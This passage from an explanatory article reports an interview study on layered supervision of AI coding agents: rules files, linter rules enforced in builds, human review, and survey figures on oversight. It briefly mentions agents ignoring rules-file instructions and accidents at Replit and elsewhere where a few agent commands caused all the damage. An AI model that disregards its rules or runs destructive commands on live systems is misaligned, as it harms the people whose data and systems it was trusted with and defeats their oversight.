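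The interviews show a division of work that Stolze and Strässle call layered supervision. Written specifications and rules files guide the agent before it writes code. Linters, tests and other automatic tools then check the code, and people review what can't be checked automatically. Each layer can catch some of what the others miss. For example, a linter can still catch a violation when the agent ignores the same rule in a rules file.

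Teams often develop new automatic checks from comments that reviewers keep making. Suppose reviewers repeatedly tell agents to save uploaded files through the company's storage library instead of writing them straight to disk. The team could turn this into an automatic rule as follows:

1. It writes a linter rule that flags any code that writes an upload to disk without using the library.
2. It adds the rule to the build, the automatic process that assembles and tests the software.
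3. If an agent breaks the rule, the build fails, and the agent has to correct the code before a person sees it.
4. Reviewers stop looking for this mistake and spend the time on something else.

The agency engineer said, "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting". The architect and the manager had added checks for duplicated code, misused packages and violations of the planned architecture. In effect, their builds enforce part of the security policy as well as rules on quality. The study doesn't report how many violations these checks caught, or how many builds failed by mistake.

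### What still needs human judgement

All five practitioners rejected letting AI work fully autonomously. In their experience, automatic checks can't show whether a design suits the rest of the system, whether a trade-off is sensible, or whether people will be able to maintain the code in a few years. The engineer at the industrial company described some AI-written code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why", and a build won't reject such code because it passes its tests.

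The agency engineer thinks people don't need to understand every line, as long as they can work out what the system is doing when it fails. The architect would require more understanding when the stakes are higher. A short-lived prototype may need no detailed review, but someone should understand every statement in a change to a live database. That advice fits the accidents at Replit and elsewhere, where a few commands caused all the damage.

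The energy company's manager described a project that accumulated AI-written changes for several months without enough review, until the team found that a substantial feature had serious architectural problems and had to rewrite it from scratch. The manager thought that people writing by hand would have produced less code and might have noticed the problems sooner. This is one person's recollection, and not all research supports the worry that AI-written code is harder to maintain. Stolze and Strässle cite a preregistered experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference in how easily others could build on code written with and without AI.

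### Review time and developer speed

If the architect's experience is typical, automatic checks that shorten review could save more time than faster code generation. The architect estimated that reviewing a feature takes three to four times as long as generating it. If an agent needs 10 minutes to write a feature and a person needs 35 to review it, an agent twice as fast would save 5 of the 45 minutes, while automatic checks that cut review time by a quarter would save almost 9. The architect also spends about two thirds of the working time refining specifications, which faster generation wouldn't shorten.

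These are estimates. Nobody timed the teams, and no team compared its speed with and without the checks. One researcher coded all the interviews. The agency engineer is also a co-author of the study, though Stolze had settled the themes before the engineer joined, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. The study is a good source of ideas about how to organise checks, but it can't show that they make code safer or teams faster.

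Stolze and Strässle also surveyed graduates of a Swiss university of applied sciences in late 2025. About 100 received an invitation and 50 replied, more than half of them technical leads or architects. Stolze and Strässle name no commercial sponsor, but the sample is small and isn't representative of developers in general.

| Answer | Respondents out of 50 |
|---|---|
| See code quality as a risk | 43 |
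| See long-term maintainability as a risk | 40 |
| Have clear company guidelines on AI tools | 24 |
| Have only informal arrangements or no monitoring | 23 |
| Want help with standards for reviewing AI-written code | 23 |
| Want tools for monitoring and tracing AI use | 15 |
| Use rules files or similar instructions | 13 |

Even in this experienced group, only about a quarter used rules files, and nearly half had no formal oversight of AI tools. Practices have probably changed since then, because agents have become much more common.

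These controls may be hardest to introduce in older codebases. The architect's team works on modern, consistent code and didn't expect its methods to transfer to systems that have grown over many years. In such systems, a new linter rule may flag thousands of existing lines, and the documents an agent reads may contradict the code. Even GitHub, which sells these tools, had a backlog of more than 20,000 secret scanning alerts across its own 15,000 repositories. Organisations can block only new violations at first and work through the old ones separately.
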